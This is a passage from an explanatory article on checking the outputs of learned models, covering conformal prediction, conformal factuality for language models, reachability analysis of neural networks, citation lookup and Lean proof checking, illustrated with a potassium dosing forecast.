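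However, the 90 per cent is an average over all patients. If 5 per cent of patients have failing kidneys, the intervals could miss every one of them and still reach 90 per cent overall by covering about 95 per cent of the others.

The margin can also serve as the alarm limit in residual monitoring, since errors should exceed 0.7 in at most one case in ten. The 2026 survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* describes an inspection system that uses conformal thresholds to sort runs into successes, known kinds of failure and unfamiliar cases.

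### When a planner chooses the action

A planner breaks exchangeability if it chooses unusual actions. The hospital's 99 errors come from doses doctors normally give, so they are little help in estimating the model's error at a dose doctors almost never give. *Safety Beyond the Training Data* (2026) adds that states and actions within a run are correlated. Successive blood tests from one patient are therefore a poor substitute for tests from 99 separate patients.

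Even if every dose is ordinary, choosing among plans can make their prediction intervals unreliable. If a program builds a 90 per cent interval for each of ten plans, with independent errors, the chance that all ten intervals contain their true values is only 35 per cent. A search for the best forecast also favours plans whose forecasts are too optimistic. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that using such intervals to select a policy voids their guarantee.

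Their remedy starts from a policy whose risk is already acceptable, such as current practice. Let π₀(a|x) be the probability that this policy takes action a in situation x, and π(a|x) the probability under the new policy. The program limits how far the new policy can depart from the old one:

limited policy ∝ min(π(a|x), β·π₀(a|x)).

Suppose doctors give the higher of two doses to 2 per cent of similar patients, while the new policy would give it to 40 per cent. With β = 3, the limit is 6 per cent, which becomes about 9 per cent when the program rescales the two probabilities to add up to 1. The program raises β step by step, estimating the risk each time by reweighting past outcomes. It stops before the estimate, including a safety margin, exceeds the risk the user has accepted.

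In one test, a small language model proposed sequences in an artificial version of protein design. The limit kept violations of the design rules under control, but without it more than 80 per cent of the model's proposals soon broke them. The method requires the exact probabilities of both policies, and no hospital has these for its doctors' decisions. It also assumes that the mix of patients stays the same, and its guarantee again holds only on average.

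Other methods let the interval adapt. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) compared several on simulated data with a target coverage of 90 per cent. On steady data, most methods were very close to the target. After a sudden shift in the average, the standard method's coverage fell to about 84 per cent, while methods that widen the interval after misses recovered. A dosing system that used such a method would widen its interval only after some predictions had missed. Adaptive methods also generally provide no probabilistic guarantee for a controller, according to *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026).

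### Deleting doubtful claims

Making a sentence less specific can make it more likely to be true, much as adding a margin of 0.7 on either side does for a numerical prediction. "Born in March" is true of more people than "born on 14 March", and an empty answer is never false. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) uses this idea to apply conformal prediction to text.

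Their program splits an answer into claims and scores each one, for example by counting how often it recurs in five other answers from the same model. It deletes every claim that scores below a threshold. To set the threshold, the researchers collect answers whose claims people have checked. For each answer, the program finds the lowest threshold at which all remaining claims are true. It sorts these thresholds and picks one using the same rank rule as for the potassium errors. If new questions are exchangeable with the old ones, at least 90 per cent of the shortened answers will contain no false claim.

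Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4. It removed about half the claims from short biographies, and the share of biographies without a false claim rose from less than a third to about 80 per cent. For example, it deleted the date of birth from a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy. The researchers had to check the claims in 50 answers per dataset by hand, whereas a hospital gets the true potassium level from the next blood test.

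In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found several weaknesses in this method by testing it on language models that answered from reference texts. At high accuracy targets, the program often deleted the whole answer, and the usual measure counts an empty answer as correct. When the researchers set the threshold using GPT-4's claims and applied it to answers from Qwen3-4B, accuracy could fall below the target, above all in mathematics. Accuracy also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding enough false claims to the calibration data brought accuracy back to the target but produced many more empty answers.

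*Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) tested eight small models and found that changing their numerical precision or the randomness of their output could break the calibration.

Deletion works better for lists of facts than for reasoning, because removing one step of an argument can leave the next without support. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) describes a version that accounts for these dependencies, but it assumes someone knows them, which is often untrue.

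Conformal prediction therefore works for both kinds of model, as long as the calibration cases resemble those the model is used on.

### Laws and limits

A program can reject impossible forecasts, such as a blood potassium below zero or of 40, without waiting for a measurement. A conservation law gives a stricter test, since a dose of 20 millimoles cannot add more than 20 millimoles to the patient's body. The law limits the blood level less tightly, because potassium also moves between blood and cells. Neither check would catch a forecast of 4.6 when the true level will be 6.2.

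Electricity grids have more exact rules. Power into each node must equal power out, and lines, generators and voltages must stay within their limits. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest between programs that prove properties of neural networks. In one set of problems, a network predicts how to run a grid, and the programs must determine whether its predictions follow these rules, within a tolerance, for every demand in a given range. These networks have between 4,000 and 680,000 parameters.

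Claims in text can also be checked against rules. Such checks catch a birth date of 30 February or a councillor who took office before being born, but they don't catch an invented birthday of 14 March.

### Every state the model can reach

Reachability analysis covers a whole range of starting states at once. Suppose a laboratory test is slightly imprecise, so a patient's potassium could be anywhere between 2.9 and 3.1, and a simple learned model predicts the next level as 0.9 times the present one plus 0.6. After one step every forecast lies between 3.21 and 3.39, and after two steps between about 3.49 and 3.65. If the upper limit stays below 5.5 throughout, the analysis has proved that no starting level in the range leads to a forecast above 5.5. Running the model from a thousand starting levels could not prove this, because the levels between them would remain unchecked.

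Because neural networks are nonlinear, *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning* (Shen and Chou, 2026) bounds the network's output with one linear function from below and another from above. The range between them contains every possible next state and becomes the input for the next step. It usually also includes some states that the model cannot reach, and this excess can grow over a long rollout, so a safe plan may fail the check.

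Shen and Chou timed their method on an untrained dynamics network with random parameters and three layers of 96 units. They also applied it to a simulated group of six drones with 72 state variables, over 100 steps covering two seconds of simulated time. The calculation took about 0.2 seconds, and the ranges for the drones' positions were on average 1.37 times as wide as those from 100,000 simulated runs. The ranges were looser for an arm with ten joints. In longer tests with a neural network controlling a drone, the range became infinite in 42 per cent of cases. Dividing the starting range into smaller parts lowered this to 24 per cent.

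The 2026 competition gives an idea of the sizes that such tools attempt:

| Network in the competition | Parameters |
|---|---|
| Drone controller with learned dynamics | 275 |
| Sentence classifier | about 4,000 |
| Vision transformers with two or three layers | 68,000–76,000 |
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million |

The table can include a network even if the tools did not solve every problem they were given for it. The problems for the largest network included changes to a single pixel. By comparison, Hansen and Wang's world model has 350 million parameters and runs for many steps.

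The tools themselves can make mistakes. In the competition, a correct answer earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 150, and "unknown" scored zero, so answering raised the expected score only when the answer had more than about a 94 per cent chance of being correct. Kalai and colleagues propose similar penalties for language models.

A proof about a model's forecasts does not guarantee what the real system will do. If the training records did not include kidney function, a program could correctly prove that every forecast stays below 5.5 while a real patient reaches 6.2. Shen and Chou state that their guarantees apply to the learned dynamics, and suggest adding a margin for the model's error, for example from conformal prediction. The combined guarantee holds only with a certain probability, and it again requires past cases that resemble the new one.

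Reachability analysis barely applies to chatbots. They are far larger than the transformers in the competition, and the analysis would require a mathematical definition of a false statement, whereas for potassium the definition can simply be "above 5.5".

### Looking up a citation

For citations, a catalogue of real works can replace such a definition. A citation can fail because the work does not exist or because details such as the author or year are wrong, as *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) explains. A program can check for both errors by searching the catalogue.

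Authors and reviewers often skip this step. According to *HALLMARK* (2026), the company GPTZero audited 4,841 papers accepted by the AI conference NeurIPS in 2025 and found invented citations in 53. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) cites an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers, which found that the share with at least one invented reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that language models with web access still invent references.

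Automated lookup also makes errors. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) tried five tools and found that they misread references and relied on incomplete databases, so a work they fail to find may still exist. *HALLMARK* notes that ICLR, another AI conference, used an automated checker in 2026 and reported a significant rate of false alarms. A match proves that the cited work exists but not that it supports the claim.

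No source yet records a patient's potassium level for tomorrow, so a dynamics model's forecast of it cannot be checked by lookup. Lookup can still check the model's inputs, for instance whether the dose in the patient's state matches the pharmacy's record.

### Running code and checking proofs

A computer can test a program written by a language model by running it and comparing the results with the expected ones. Such tests cover only the inputs someone chose, while a proof can cover all of them. *Lean* (de Moura, 2026) describes how a general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a widely used data compression library, in the language Lean. The new version passed the library's tests, and the AI then proved the code correct for every possible input.

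Lean is a programming language and proof assistant that checks that each step of a proof follows from the rules of logic. A small core program does the checking, so the result does not depend on whether a person or a language model wrote the proof, or on how confident the author sounded.

In 2026 this kind of checking was applied to some of the hardest results in mathematics. The earlier formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines (Hales, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, 2026). In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days and 13 million lines. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, with the help of AI. The Lean community expressed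 full confidence in the proof after computer checks, according to News Made Clear's *Lean community backs Anthropic mathematician’s Riemann hypothesis proof* (2026).

A language model's proof is more verifiable than any potassium forecast, because a reader can check the whole proof before relying on it and no later event can overturn it. Before giving a dose, a doctor can have at most an interval that contains the actual potassium level for 90 per cent of patients on average.

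The checker guarantees only the statement it was given. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, gives the example of a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed but would reject any attempted proof.

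A mismatch can also be less obvious. Of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, 290 came with Lean code. For about 38 of these, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did. The three papers withdrawn over a sign error had no Lean code.

Experts must still check that the formal statement matches the intended one, which sometimes involves thousands of lines of definitions. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman calls believing a Lean-checked result "basically an appeal to authority" for anyone who has not studied the proof. But a sceptic can repeat the Lean check. Xena's author did this for the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, using a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.
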